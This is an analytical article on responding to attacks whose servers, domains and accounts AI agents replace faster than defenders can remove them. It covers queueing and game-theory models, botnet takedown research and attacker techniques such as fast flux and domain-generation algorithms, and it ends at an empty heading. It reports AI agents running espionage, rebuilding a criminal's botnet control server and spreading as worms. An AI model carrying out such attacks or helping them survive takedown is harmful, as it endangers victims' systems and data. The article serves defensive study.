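# Incident response against AI-operated attack infrastructure that resists takedown

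## Incident response, takedowns and attacks run by AI

Incident response is the organised work of detecting an attack on computer systems, stopping its spread, removing the attacker and restoring normal operation. Most of this happens on machines the victim owns. Attackers also depend on things outside the victim's network, such as a rented server in another country or a recently bought web address. Defenders have long tried to remove or seize these too, and doing so is called a takedown.

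A takedown interrupts an attack only until the attacker replaces what was lost, so it protects victims far less when a new server takes ten minutes to set up than when it takes a week. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, can plan and carry out many steps without a person directing each one, and they can now do some of this replacement work. This raises the question of how defenders can contain an attack whose parts are replaced faster than people can remove them.

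### From detection to recovery

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used guide to incident response. The 2012 edition described the work as a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that informed the next round of preparation. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), spreads the same activities over six broader functions, three of which (detect, respond and recover) make up the response itself. NIST revised the model because recovery now often takes weeks or months, whereas in 2012 most organisations finished with an incident in a day or two.

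Suppose a clerk opens a malicious attachment. The program inside installs itself and contacts a server the attacker runs, to get instructions and send back any data it has found. This channel between the attacker and the compromised machines is called command and control, or C2. A botnet is a set of compromised devices that one attacker controls together.

Detection begins when monitoring software flags the unusual traffic. The software also flags a lot of other activity, so a person or program has to triage the alerts, sorting them by whether they are real and how urgent they are. If the alert proves real, the firm declares an incident and moves to containment, which Nelson and colleagues define as preventing the incident from expanding. In the clerk's case, that means disconnecting the computer from the office network and disabling the clerk's account.

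Eradication removes every foothold, including the malware, the breached accounts and the flaw that let the attacker in. The NIST guide warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on systems nobody thought to check. During recovery, responders restore machines from clean backups, change passwords and confirm that everything works. They may even need new hardware if the attacker is very skilled and some of the methods used remain unknown.

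The stages can conflict. Cutting the attacker off at once limits the damage but ends the chance to watch what they do and learn where else they are hiding. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to balance limiting damage against gathering information, and add that deliberate delay is dangerous because the attacker may use it to reach other systems.

Takedown happens alongside this work. Once defenders have found an address the attacker uses, the firm or a security company can report it to the business that hosts the server, or the authorities can obtain a court order. Defenders sometimes redirect the address to their own server, called a sinkhole, rather than switching it off, so that compromised machines report to them instead of the attacker. This also lets them estimate how many machines are infected and where they are.

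A takedown may matter less to the clerk's employer than it seems, because the firm can block the attacker's server at its own firewall without asking anyone. Other victims, who have not noticed anything yet, gain the most. A takedown also leaves the malware on infected computers, where it keeps trying to contact the attacker's server. An attacker with a recovery channel (a second route to the same machines, such as a list of spare addresses built into the malware) can therefore regain control of them.

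### What an attack rests on

An attack of this sort stands on several layers, and different parties have the power to remove each.

| Layer | Who can remove it | What the attacker must do to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name, which infected machines look up to find the server | The registrar that sold it or the registry that runs its ending (such as .com), sometimes under a court order | Register another name and get the infected machines to use it |
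| Server | The hosting company, or police with a warrant | Rent another, install the control software and direct traffic to it |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider | Open another, with a working payment method and perhaps proof of identity, or steal one |
| Compromised machines | Their owners; internet providers can block their traffic | Break into other machines, or back into the same ones |
| Stolen credentials | The organisation that issued them, by resetting passwords and cancelling access tokens | Steal more, or use others already in stock |
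| Access to an AI model | The AI company, if it hosts the model | Get another account, change companies, or run a downloaded model |
| Human operator | Police and prosecutors | Recruit or train someone else |

As the right-hand column shows, some inputs are far harder to replace than others. Servers were close to disposable long before AI agents, because attackers could use fast flux (changing the internet addresses behind a domain name every few minutes) and cloud resources that exist only for minutes or hours. A new domain name is also cheap, but the attacker can't use it to control infected machines until they receive it. An attack also needs the inputs further down the table, such as stolen access, a verified identity, money and computing power, which can't be replaced quickly. Removing one of these does more lasting damage to the attack than removing yet another server.

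A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can watch for abuse and cut off attackers by closing their accounts. The AI company Anthropic ended a spying campaign this way, which it disclosed in November 2025, after attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* attributes both the discovery and the cut-off to the attackers' choice of a proprietary model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and then only someone who controls those machines can stop it.

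Attackers may be able to replace an AI account that has been closed. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarising research by Google, reports that prices for stolen AI credentials more than doubled in 2026. That could be because bans are having an effect or because more criminals want accounts. In one intrusion, the attacker used a leaked access token to set up AI services inside the victim's cloud. The victim can remove this kind of model access if they find it.

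The human operator used to be the scarcest resource in an attack operation. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, an analysis of more than 200 logged sessions between a Russian-speaking criminal and Google's Gemini CLI agent, gives some reason to think this is changing. The instructions for running and rebuilding the criminal's botnet fit in three text files totaling about five kilobytes, and TrendAI argues that files like these make operators replaceable. This is plausible, but the logs cover one man using his own files, and nobody has yet documented a novice running a botnet from such files.

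### Noticing, deciding, acting

Response time is the time it takes to notice the problem, to get a decision from somebody with the authority to make it, and to act on that decision. The following timeline is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.

| Time | Event | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:00 | Malware reaches the payroll server from the clerk's computer, and monitoring software raises an alert | – |
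| Saturday 08:30 | An analyst starts her shift and opens the alert | Noticing: 6.5 hours |
| Saturday 13:00 | She has confirmed the attack, reached the finance director by telephone and got permission to disconnect payroll | Deciding: 4.5 hours |
| Saturday 13:30 | An administrator isolates both machines and disables the clerk's account | Acting: 0.5 hours |
| Saturday 14:00 | The analyst sends her evidence to the company hosting the attacker's server | Reporting: 0.5 hours |
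| Monday 09:00 | The hosting company's abuse desk opens her message | Noticing: 43 hours |
| Monday 13:00 | Staff satisfy themselves that their customer is the attacker, and not one more victim | Deciding: 4 hours |
| Monday 14:00 | They suspend the server | Acting: 1 hour |

The whole process takes 60 hours, only an hour and a half of which is spent acting. The rest passes because people sleep, work office hours, and want to be sure before they switch off something a business depends on, not because anyone was careless.

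If the attacker has the same habits, he notices the loss on Monday evening and has a new server working by 14:00 on Tuesday, so the takedown gives every victim a full day of relief. If instead a program checks the server every minute and starts a replacement within 15 minutes, the same 60 hours of effort give each victim only 15 minutes. The defenders did equally good work in both cases, but the attacker's rebuild rate, the number of working replacements he can bring into use per hour or per day, was higher in the second.

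Defenders can automate too. Software could have isolated the clerk's computer at one minute past two, before any analyst was awake. Nelson and colleagues recommend letting human responders choose containment measures by hand, but they list automated containment only as something to consider, along with authorising internet and cloud providers in advance to act on the organisation's behalf. The caution is understandable, since a false alarm could take payroll offline, and they also note that leadership may keep the final say over shutting down critical services. But whenever a person has to make the decision, the response depends on that person's working hours. The abuse desk is even harder to speed up, because it belongs to another company, which has to protect its own customers from mistaken suspensions.

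### Adaptive and AI-operated

"Adaptive" and "AI-operated" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An attack is adaptive when its next move depends on what the defenders have just done. For example, the attacker might choose a different registrar after losing a domain, or switch to another kind of traffic after a firewall blocks the first. Infrastructure is AI-operated when AI agents set up, run or replace its servers, accounts, domains or communication channels during the attack.

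Attack infrastructure can be AI-operated without being adaptive, or the reverse. A fast-flux network changes its addresses on a timer whether or not anyone is blocking them, so it is automatic but not adaptive. A gang that moves to a new domain within days after its old one is seized is adaptive, even with no AI involved. An ordinary takedown will stop an AI agent that runs a control server competently but has no plan for losing it. The problem for defenders arises when an agent both runs the infrastructure and responds to its removal faster than any abuse desk can act.

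In *A double-edged bleeding edge*, the security company Sophos proposes a scale for how much of an attack AI performs. In AI-generated attacks, a person uses something a model produced. In AI-augmented attacks, a model assists while the attack is running. In AI-orchestrated attacks, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps. Sophos says these are still rare in the wild. Judging takedowns requires a slightly different dividing line, based on who decides to replace a lost server and who replaces it.

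At the lowest degree of AI involvement, AI writes tools for a human operator. The operator may get more and better malware, but still has to notice that a server is down and replace it, so a takedown sets the operator back about as much as it always did. Most documented misuse is of this kind. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used the company's models to develop capabilities, chiefly malware. Only 54 had used them for lateral movement (moving from one machine to the next inside a victim's network), and manipulation of cloud infrastructure was uncommon.

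Those figures cover only people whom one company caught using its own models, so they leave out anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware. Guru and colleagues also sorted the activity by a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which has no entry for an agent directing an attack by itself. A count of this kind can show that a model configured a server, but not whether the model or its user decided that a new server was needed.

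At the middle degree, AI carries out the steps and a person supervises. The best-known case is the spying campaign of November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that a human operator set groups of agents to work, and that the agents performed 80 to 90% of the tactical operations. Anthropic lists tasks from reconnaissance to data exfiltration, but does not include replacing lost infrastructure among them.

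The botnet in TrendAI's logs comes closer. After firewalls and antivirus software began blocking the criminal's old arrangement, he told the agent to study his migration notes, and six minutes later it had a new control server running. The six minutes made the headline, but it took two hours and forty minutes to get the whole botnet working again. He gave the order at 12:42. When he came back from a break at 14:20, no infected machines had connected, and the agent took until 15:12 to work out that the old server was still receiving part of the traffic. He shut that server down, and by 15:22 all the machines were back. More than half of the total time was spent waiting for him to return from his break. The move was also planned, and the old server was still up, so it was an easier test than recovering after a seizure.

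At the highest degree of automation, AI chooses and replaces the infrastructure itself, without a person involved. There is little evidence of this so far. In September 2026 SiliconANGLE described a Google report on an attacker whose agents handled troubleshooting and rotated internet addresses without an operator, though Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack in the wild. Two months later it had seen one, which Otto (2026) describes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The system compared widely used software before and after security fixes, inferred the flaw, then wrote and launched an attack, all unattended. Otto doesn't report what the system would do if someone seized its server, and recovering from a seizure is a separate ability from breaking in. The most direct report of that ability is the phrase "self-migrating command-and-control"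 in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), about an intrusion at the AI-hosting company in July 2026.

Direct evidence about attacks of this last kind is therefore scarce, and almost all of it dates from 2026. Any account of how to contain them must also draw on mathematical models, observations of live criminal networks, the history and measured effects of botnet takedowns, field reports of less autonomous attacks, laboratory experiments, trials of automated response, and the documents that govern who may remove what.

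## Mathematical models of removal against rebuilding

Suppose an attacker brings r new nodes into use every hour, where a node is any working part of the attack, such as a server, a domain or an account. Each node survives for T hours on average before defenders remove it. The average number active at any moment is then

N = r × T

An attacker who adds 10 nodes an hour, each lasting 48 hours, maintains about 480 nodes. If defenders cut the lifetime to 2 hours, the number falls to 20. If the attacker then rebuilds ten times as fast, it rises to 200, and defenders would have to remove each node within 12 minutes to return it to 20.

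The formula is a case of Little's law, a theorem about queues that also relates the number of customers in a shop to how fast they arrive and how long they stay. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) reviews work on the law since Little published a proof in 1961. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and lifetimes, as long as the long-run averages are stable.

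T has to be the mean lifetime, which a few long-lived nodes can push far above the median. For domains that criminals registered for phishing, *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a median of 16.3 days until detection but a mean of 206.4 days. Suppose 90% of an attacker's nodes last 2 hours and the other 10%, which nobody reports, last 200 hours. The mean is 21.8 hours, so at 10 new nodes an hour the attacker has 218 active. Halving the lifetime of the short-lived nodes reduces that only to 209, while halving the lifetime of the unreported nodes reduces it to 118. A hosting company that improves its median response time may therefore barely reduce the number of active nodes.

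### When reports pile up

The removal time T depends partly on the attacker, which N = rT does not show. The people who handle reports have limited capacity, so each removal takes longer when the attacker works faster. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this for software vulnerabilities, which appear at random, stay unknown until the defender discovers them, and then queue for a patch. If γ vulnerabilities arrive per hour and the team can patch μ per hour, each one spends an average of 1/(μ − γ) hours in the queue.

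The same arithmetic applies to an abuse desk. If the desk can handle 12 reports an hour and 10 arrive, it closes each report half an hour after it arrives, on average, and 5 reported nodes are active at a time. At 11 an hour, closing a report takes an hour and 11 nodes are active. At 11.9 an hour, it takes ten hours and 119 nodes are active, so an attacker who speeds up by 19%, from 10 to 11.9, has 24 times as many active nodes. At 12 an hour or more, the backlog grows without limit.

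Cosandal and colleagues also prove how best to divide a fixed budget between discovering vulnerabilities and patching them, if increasing either rate by the same amount costs the same. The discovery rate should equal μ − γ, the patching rate minus the rate at which new vulnerabilities arrive. With 10 arrivals an hour and a combined rate of 20 an hour for discovery and patching, the best split is 5 for discovery and 15 for patching, and a vulnerability then lasts 24 minutes on average. Putting 1 into discovery and 19 into patching raises the average to 67 minutes. Takedowns can be just as unbalanced. In the payroll example, nearly all of the hosting company's delay came before anyone opened the message.

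Both sides can use AI, and one might expect the effects to cancel out. In a numerical example, Cosandal and colleagues raised offensive and defensive capability by the same factor and found that they didn't. Patching kept up, but the growth in the number of attackers overtook the discovery of vulnerabilities, and the expected number of exploits per vulnerability became infinite. (Most vulnerabilities still attract only a finite number of exploits. The average diverges because a few stay open long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers.)

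Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* that equal automation on both sides can increase the rate of successful exploits. Multiplying every rate in Cosandal and colleagues' model by the same number would only make the same process run faster, so the danger comes from AI speeding up some steps more than others. In takedowns, the step it speeds up least is probably the decision to suspend a server.

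### What it costs to stay active

If each node lasts T hours, an attacker who wants to keep N nodes active has to replace N/T of them every hour, which costs Nc/T an hour at a price of c per node. With illustrative prices, 20 nodes at $1 each cost $0.42 an hour if they last 48 hours. Cutting their lifetime to 2 hours raises the cost to $10 an hour, or $240 a day, which a successful ransomware gang could easily afford. If each node instead costs $50 because it needs a new verified identity, the same 20 nodes with a 2-hour lifetime cost $500 an hour, or $12,000 a day. Defenders would have to remove each $1 node within 2.4 minutes to impose the same cost through speed alone.

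This is why hard-to-replace inputs matter. An AI agent can set up a server for almost nothing, but it still needs an identity to rent one. The defender's advantage will shrink if AI also makes identities easy to forge, because c will fall. The advantage also depends on how many servers the attacker can rent with one identity. If a single $50 identity is enough to rent 50 servers, it adds only $1 to the price of each, unless the provider closes all 50 when it finds one.

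An attacker who is after money will give up when a node earns less over its lifetime than it costs. To break even over 2 hours, a $1 node has to earn 50 cents an hour and a $50 node has to earn $25 an hour. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) derives a similar cut-off for a race to find a vulnerability. The attacker stays out if the defender's discovery rate times the repair rate exceeds the value of the prize times the productivity of the attacker's search, divided by the cost of searching. If AI made searching ten times cheaper, the product of the defender's two rates would have to be ten times as large, which would happen if each rate rose a little more than threefold. A government that badly wants a particular secret values the prize very highly, so this kind of deterrence works better against ordinary criminals.

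### Removing every channel at once

So far each node has counted equally, but an attacker with several recovery channels needs only one to survive. Suppose there are five, and defenders have a 90% chance of removing each, independently. They remove all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the attacker recovers about two times in five. To have a 90% chance of removing all five, defenders would need about a 98% chance of removing each one. If there is a sixth channel that nobody has found, the chance of complete removal is zero.

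The timing of removals also matters. Suppose defenders remove each of the attacker's five channels once a week, on no common schedule, and the attacker takes a day to restore each one. Each channel is down one day in seven, but all five are down together only (1/7)⁵ of the time, or about half an hour a year. If defenders remove all five on the same morning, the same number of removals keeps them all down for a full day, which defenders can use to clean compromised machines before the attacker reaches them again.

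### Attacks that spread by themselves

Some attacks can rebuild without a central server because each compromised machine breaks into others. Suppose a machine infects β others per hour, and defenders clean or isolate it after D hours on average. Before then, it infects an average of R = βD others. Those infect R² more, which infect R³, and so on.

If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) machines, which is 2 machines when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, each generation is larger than the last. At R = 1.1, the fiftieth generation has about 117 machines for every one at the start, and growth slows only once the attack begins to run out of targets. The spread therefore stops only if defenders clean machines, on average, before they infect one more, so defenders can miss some machines and still stop it. An attack can also keep spreading when some break-ins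 fail. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), individual break-ins were fragile, but the surviving copies kept trying until one worked.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, used simulations to work out how quickly defenders would have to react to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. They based the simulated worm on Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours in July 2001. Each infected machine tried 10 random internet addresses per second, and 360,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. An infected machine therefore took about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim, so the deadline for isolating it, according to the threshold, was also about 20 minutes.

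Moore and colleagues first simulated a worm spreading under ideal conditions, in which every machine on the internet took part in the defence and learned of each infection at the same moment. They counted a defence as completely effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Blocking the addresses of infected machines met that standard only if defenders reacted in under 20 minutes. Filtering out traffic that matched the worm's code allowed them 2 hours to react.

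The deadlines differ because an address blocklist has to list each infected machine separately, so the delay before blocking begins again with every new infection. A filter based on one description of the worm's code works against all copies at once. Moore and colleagues note that such filtering would be no better than blocking addresses if the worm took a different form on every machine. An AI-run attack that writes new code for each target could come close to this, leaving defenders with the shorter deadline.

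Defenders had much less time to respond to faster worms. To keep infections to 10% at 100 attempts per second, they had to react within 3 minutes if they blocked addresses, or within 18 minutes if they used filtering. At 1,000 attempts per second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

Under realistic conditions, reacting quickly wasn't enough to contain a worm. When customer networks covering 75% of the internet's separately run networks filtered traffic with a 2-hour reaction time, the original slow worm still infected over a quarter of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues then modeled filtering by the 100 best-connected internet providers. Against a worm making 100 attempts per second, these providers couldn't keep infections below 18% even if they reacted in under a second, because the worm spread along the few routes they didn't cover.

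*AgentWorm* (2026) applies the threshold to attacks that pass from one AI agent to another. In its model, each agent has five active connections, and people or software clean 5% of infected agents per round of interaction. Cleaned agents can be infected again. Spread was 21 to 32 times the threshold. By the model's formulas, such an outbreak levels off with 95 to 97% of agents infected, and stopping it would require cleaning roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of infected agents every round, which occasional manual checks can't do. The model treats all agents as equally connected, though, and a real network may have bottlenecks that defenders can close.

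### Taking back control without seeing the attacker

Defenders can also remove an attacker they haven't noticed by changing passwords or rebuilding machines from clean copies on a schedule. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models how often to do this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can move to take control at any time, but neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who had control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they were in control, minus a penalty for moving.

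In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals, with random starting points. If a defender resets a server once a day and an attacker retakes it every hour, the reset falls at a random point within the attacker's hour, so the attacker regains control half an hour later on average. The defender therefore controls the server for an average of half an hour per day, or 1/48 of the time. In general, the slower player's share of control is the slower rate divided by twice the faster rate, here 1/(2 × 24).

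| How often the defender resets | Defender's share of the time, against an attacker who returns hourly |
|---|---|
| Once a day | 2% |
| Every 6 hours | 8% |
| Every hour | 50% |
| Every 10 minutes | 92% |
| Every minute | 99% |

Resetting every six hours instead of daily takes four times the work and still leaves the attacker in control 92% of the time. Most of the gain comes as the defender begins to reset as often as the attacker retakes control, and then more often. Share of control can also be misleading, since an attacker who needs only ten minutes to copy a database will succeed despite hourly resets, and often despite more frequent ones.

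A predictable schedule is worse still if the attacker can learn it. Someone with a stolen password can find out when it changed by trying to log in, but the owner can't tell whether it was stolen. Van Dijk and colleagues show that an attacker who learns the timing will move immediately after each reset, which cuts the defender's share to practically nothing. The defender can prevent this by resetting at random times, chosen so that the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one. The attacker then does best by returning at regular intervals. Random timing barely lowers the defender's share compared with a regular schedule the attacker hasn't learned, and at an average of one reset a day against an hourly attacker, it is still about 2%.

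A defender who resets a server often enough can make the attacker give up. Suppose each return costs the attacker as much as two hours of control are worth. If the defender resets at regular intervals of less than four hours, an attacker who doesn't know the schedule loses money on average, because he can expect to hold the server for less than half of each interval. An attacker who knows the schedule can hold it for the whole interval, so the defender has to reset more often than every two hours. Deterrence is worthwhile for the defender only if a reset costs less than it costs the attacker to come back. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend making resets cheap, and see great potential in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that software can replace from a clean image. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to refreshing such machines, resetting passwords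 and changing encryption keys. If AI agents make it cheaper for the attacker to come back, the defender has to reset more often to deter him.

FlipIt also assumes that a reset removes the attacker completely. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to multiple resources because real systems have several ways in. In one version, summarised by *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), a player has to take every resource to win, and in another any one is enough. With five recovery channels, the defender needs to take all five because the attacker needs only one. Resetting a single server every ten minutes won't help much if the attacker can get back in through a stolen administrator account.

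### Which machines to remove

In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass instructions to one another instead of getting them from a central server. Defenders can rarely remove every machine, and earlier research advised starting with those that have the most connections. Yen and Reiter (2012) found in *Revisiting Botnet Models and Their Implications for Takedown Strategies* that this can be the wrong choice. They simulated networks of 5,000 machines and removed 2% to 10% of the machines in various ways.

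Removing the best-connected machines did far more damage to the network than removing machines at random. It worked less well when those machines were mostly linked to each other, because defenders then removed one tight cluster while the rest of the network kept working. Yen and Reiter got better results by targeting well-connected machines whose neighbours had few links to each other. Such machines tend to be bridges between groups. Removing them slowed communication more than any other method tested, although another method, which also looked for machines that keep those around them connected, seemed better at cutting machines off entirely.

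Bridges were also the hardest to replace. Yen and Reiter let each machine that lost a neighbour connect to another one nearby, much as real botnets do when they exchange lists of known machines. After defenders removed 2% of machines at random, some networks recovered so well that messages took shorter paths than before. When defenders removed 10%, choosing bridges rather than the best-connected machines could change the repaired network's communication efficiency by 0.2, on a scale where 1 is its original efficiency.

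How far this applies depends on whether real botnets are clustered in this way. Yen and Reiter simulated how one botnet, Waledac, chose its connections, and found substantial clustering. They found even more among 13 machines infected by another botnet, Storm, but all 13 were in the same research network and may have been unusually likely to contact each other. Finding bridges also requires knowing which of a machine's neighbours are in contact with each other. No single defender sees the whole network, but when Yen and Reiter split a highly clustered network into 200 parts and chose targets separately in each, the share of machines that stayed connected rose by only 5%.

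The simulated machines repaired the network by picking new neighbours at random, and the researchers left deliberate redesign for later work. An AI agent that could see which removals had done the most damage might add spare links between parts of the network in advance.

### What the models leave out

The largest omission is learning. With r and T fixed, neither side improves. Suppose an attacker places half of his new servers with companies that remove them in 2 hours and half with companies that take 48. The average lifetime is 25 hours, so at 10 new servers an hour he has 250 running. If he notices the difference and moves everything to the slower companies, he has 480, even though no company has become slower. Defenders also learn, for example by recognising how an attacker names his domains. *QFlip* (2019) adds to FlipIt a player that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and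 error, to adapt to its opponent's timing. Van Dijk and colleagues thought the case where both sides adapt was the hardest, and left it open.

The calculation for five recovery channels was based on the assumption that each removal succeeds or fails independently of the others. If all five channels depend on one registrar, a single court order could remove them together, and the chance of complete success rises from 59% towards 90%. But if the registrar refuses, all five survive. Defenders therefore benefit from finding what the channels share, such as a payment card or a cloud account.

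The simple formulas ignore budget limits. An attacker with $50,000 can pay $0.42 an hour for over thirteen years, but $500 an hour for only about four days. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) criticises traditional models for largely ignoring the budgets of both sides. How defenders spend their budget can matter as much as its size. Using records of more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software, Yun and colleagues tested a program that learned when to spend more or less on patching. It cut the average number of open vulnerabilities by over 90% compared with existing practice, on the same total budget. Nobody has shown a comparable gain for takedowns, where the work falls to separate companies that don't share a budget.

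Finally, none of these formulas counts harm to bystanders, so faster removal looks better in all of them. Moore and colleagues warn that blocking addresses can cut off uninfected machines if detection makes mistakes, but their simulations don't include such mistakes. If an attacker controls 20 of a hosting company's 100,000 servers, an automatic rule that catches 95% of malicious servers and wrongly flags one legitimate server in a thousand would shut down 19 of the attacker's servers and about 100 legitimate ones. The attacker would replace the 19 servers within minutes, but some of the legitimate customers might be offline for days.

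## How attackers make infrastructure disposable: observations of live networks

The models treat an attacker's rebuild rate and server lifetime as inputs. In practice, attackers usually put disposable components in front of valuable ones, so that defenders remove only the disposable ones. But infected machines need some way to find the attacker again, so each of these techniques leaves something in place that defenders can look for.

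### Fast flux

When a program looks up a domain name, the domain name system (DNS) returns the internet address of a server. Attackers who use fast flux typically change that address every 3 to 5 minutes, according to *Fast Flux*, an advisory that the US National Security Agency issued in April 2025 with agencies from four countries. One domain can go through hundreds of addresses in a day. Most of these addresses belong to compromised computers that relay traffic to the attacker's real server, and by the time anyone blocks one, the domain points to another.

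In single flux, only these addresses change. The name servers, which answer lookups for the domain, stay the same, and defenders can report them. In double flux, the name servers change as well. Both kinds depend on the domain name, so if the registrar suspends it, machines that rely on the name can no longer use it to reach any of the addresses. A firm can protect its own machines sooner by using a DNS service that refuses to look up known malicious names, though the NSA warns customers not to assume that such services block fast flux automatically.

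Fast-flux domains are fairly conspicuous, but they look much like content delivery networks, which serve legitimate websites from many locations at once. Fast flux needs a very short time-to-live, the period for which a computer may reuse a DNS answer, and it uses many addresses scattered around the world. Delivery networks share both features. The advisory recommends exempting the delivery networks an organisation expects to see, but concedes that telling the two apart quickly is still difficult.

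Criminals don't need the skill to build any of this. The advisory reproduces an advertisement from a hosting company that offers fast flux as a setting in its control panel. The customer adds a dummy server that passes visitors on to the real one, so complaints and blocklist entries affect the dummy instead. The ransomware groups Hive and Nefilim have used fast flux, as has the Russian hacking group Gamaredon.

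### Domain-generation algorithms

Fast flux fails if defenders take down the domain, so some malware can compute new domain names. The algorithm starts from an input available to both the attacker and the infected machines, such as the current date, and produces the same list for both. The attacker registers one name from the list and waits for the machines to try it. If defenders seize that name, the attacker registers another.

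*SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) describes how Gameover Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of the Zeus banking malware, used such an algorithm as a recovery channel. A machine that had gone seven days without an update first tried some addresses built into the malware. If those failed, it tried a list of 1,000 domain names that changed every week. The attacker had to register only one of them, but defenders had to deal with all 1,000 every week, which meant coordinating several registries, as they had against the Conficker worm.

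The malware's list of domain names has to be predictable, so researchers who extract the algorithm that generates it can compute future names too, and registries can block them in advance. Some attackers have used trending topics on Twitter instead of the date. Nobody can know these ahead of time, so the attacker also has to register names quickly. Failed lookups can also reveal infected machines. A machine that tries 1,000 names in random order, only one of which works, will fail about 500 times on average before it succeeds, and these failures show up in its owner's DNS logs.

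### Peer-to-peer botnets

A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server for defenders to take down. It also has no central authority to verify its members, because defenders could attack that too. Its machines therefore have to accept messages from unknown machines, which allows researchers to join the network.

In November 2012, Rossow and colleagues mapped all eleven peer-to-peer botnets then active, using two methods. A crawler requests one infected machine's list of other members, then contacts the machines on that list and requests theirs. It misses many machines behind home routers and firewalls because they don't accept incoming connections. A sensor joins the botnet and waits for other machines to contact it, so it can detect these hidden machines, which can still make outgoing connections. The researchers placed sensors in seven of the botnets three weeks before counting, so that other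 machines had time to discover them.

| Botnet | Addresses the crawler found in 24 hours | Addresses that contacted the sensor | How well it resisted sinkholing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 | Very well, because machines kept contacts that had proved reliable |
| Zeus, peer-to-peer version | 63,976 | 193,495 | Well, because it blocked overactive contacts and had recovery channels |
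| ZeroAccess, version 2 (largest of four networks) | 350,436 | 443,039 | Poorly, because new contacts easily displaced old ones |
| Kelihos, version 3 | 15,017 | Not measured | Poorly, for the same reason |

A crawler alone would have underestimated the size of Sality by a factor of 40. Sensors overcount, because they count a machine again when its address changes. In Zeus, where each machine had a permanent identifier, the sensor recorded 193,495 addresses but only about 140,000 machines. The population also changed during the count, with up to 25,000 new infections a day.

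To sinkhole a peer-to-peer botnet, defenders have to add their own machines to the infected machines' peer lists, push the genuine entries off, and keep the infected machines from using a recovery channel. Rossow and colleagues tested prototypes of these steps on live botnets. Sinkholing had already disabled two earlier versions of Kelihos, and they expected it to work on the third. They concluded that sinkholing Zeus would succeed only temporarily as long as its recovery channels remained.

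They also tested partitioning on single machines, cutting them off from other infected machines without redirecting them to a sinkhole. Partitioning a whole botnet would be nearly impossible to undo, and defenders would lose the chance to identify the victims. Machines behind routers stayed cut off unless a recovery channel reconnected them. Machines that accepted incoming connections recovered quickly, because other infected machines still listed them. These tests covered only parts of a takedown, so they can't show that a complete one would last.

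Some botnets may survive only because nobody has seriously tried to remove them. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived botnets in the study but also one of the easier ones to sinkhole.

### Residential proxies and bulletproof hosting

A residential proxy network relays its customers' traffic through phones, routers and computers in people's homes. Some owners agreed to this, perhaps in the small print of a free app, while others have malware on their devices. A customer of a commercial network such as NetNut can switch to another household's IP address within seconds. Each request looks like ordinary home traffic to the target.

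Blocking these addresses one at a time achieves little and can hurt the wrong people. When Rossow and colleagues tracked Zeus, 19% of infected machines appeared at more than one address within 24 hours, often probably because an internet provider had assigned a new one. An address that a firm blocks in the morning may belong to a different family by evening. Defenders are more effective when they look for behaviour that stays the same across addresses, such as one account logging in from three countries within an hour. The proxy network depends on the servers that assign customers to homes and on the software installed in those homes, and an attacker needs an account to use it.

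Bulletproof hosting companies rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six countries, reports that some demand burdensome paperwork before considering a takedown request. Providers increasingly resell servers rented or stolen from legitimate companies. Defenders can try to block a provider's whole network by its autonomous system number, which identifies the network to the rest of the internet. But the provider can get a new number in two to five business days and move its addresses to it.

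A bulletproof host still needs other companies to carry its traffic and rent it equipment, so CISA's guide asks internet providers to check who their customers are. It suggests making new customers send a verification code instead of receiving one, because bulletproof hosts often use email addresses and phone numbers that can only receive. It also proposes an industry code of conduct under which providers would block a host's malicious IP addresses for, say, 90 days, ask for confirmation that the abusive customers had gone, and repeat the block if nothing had changed.

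### Cloud resources, public services and blockchains

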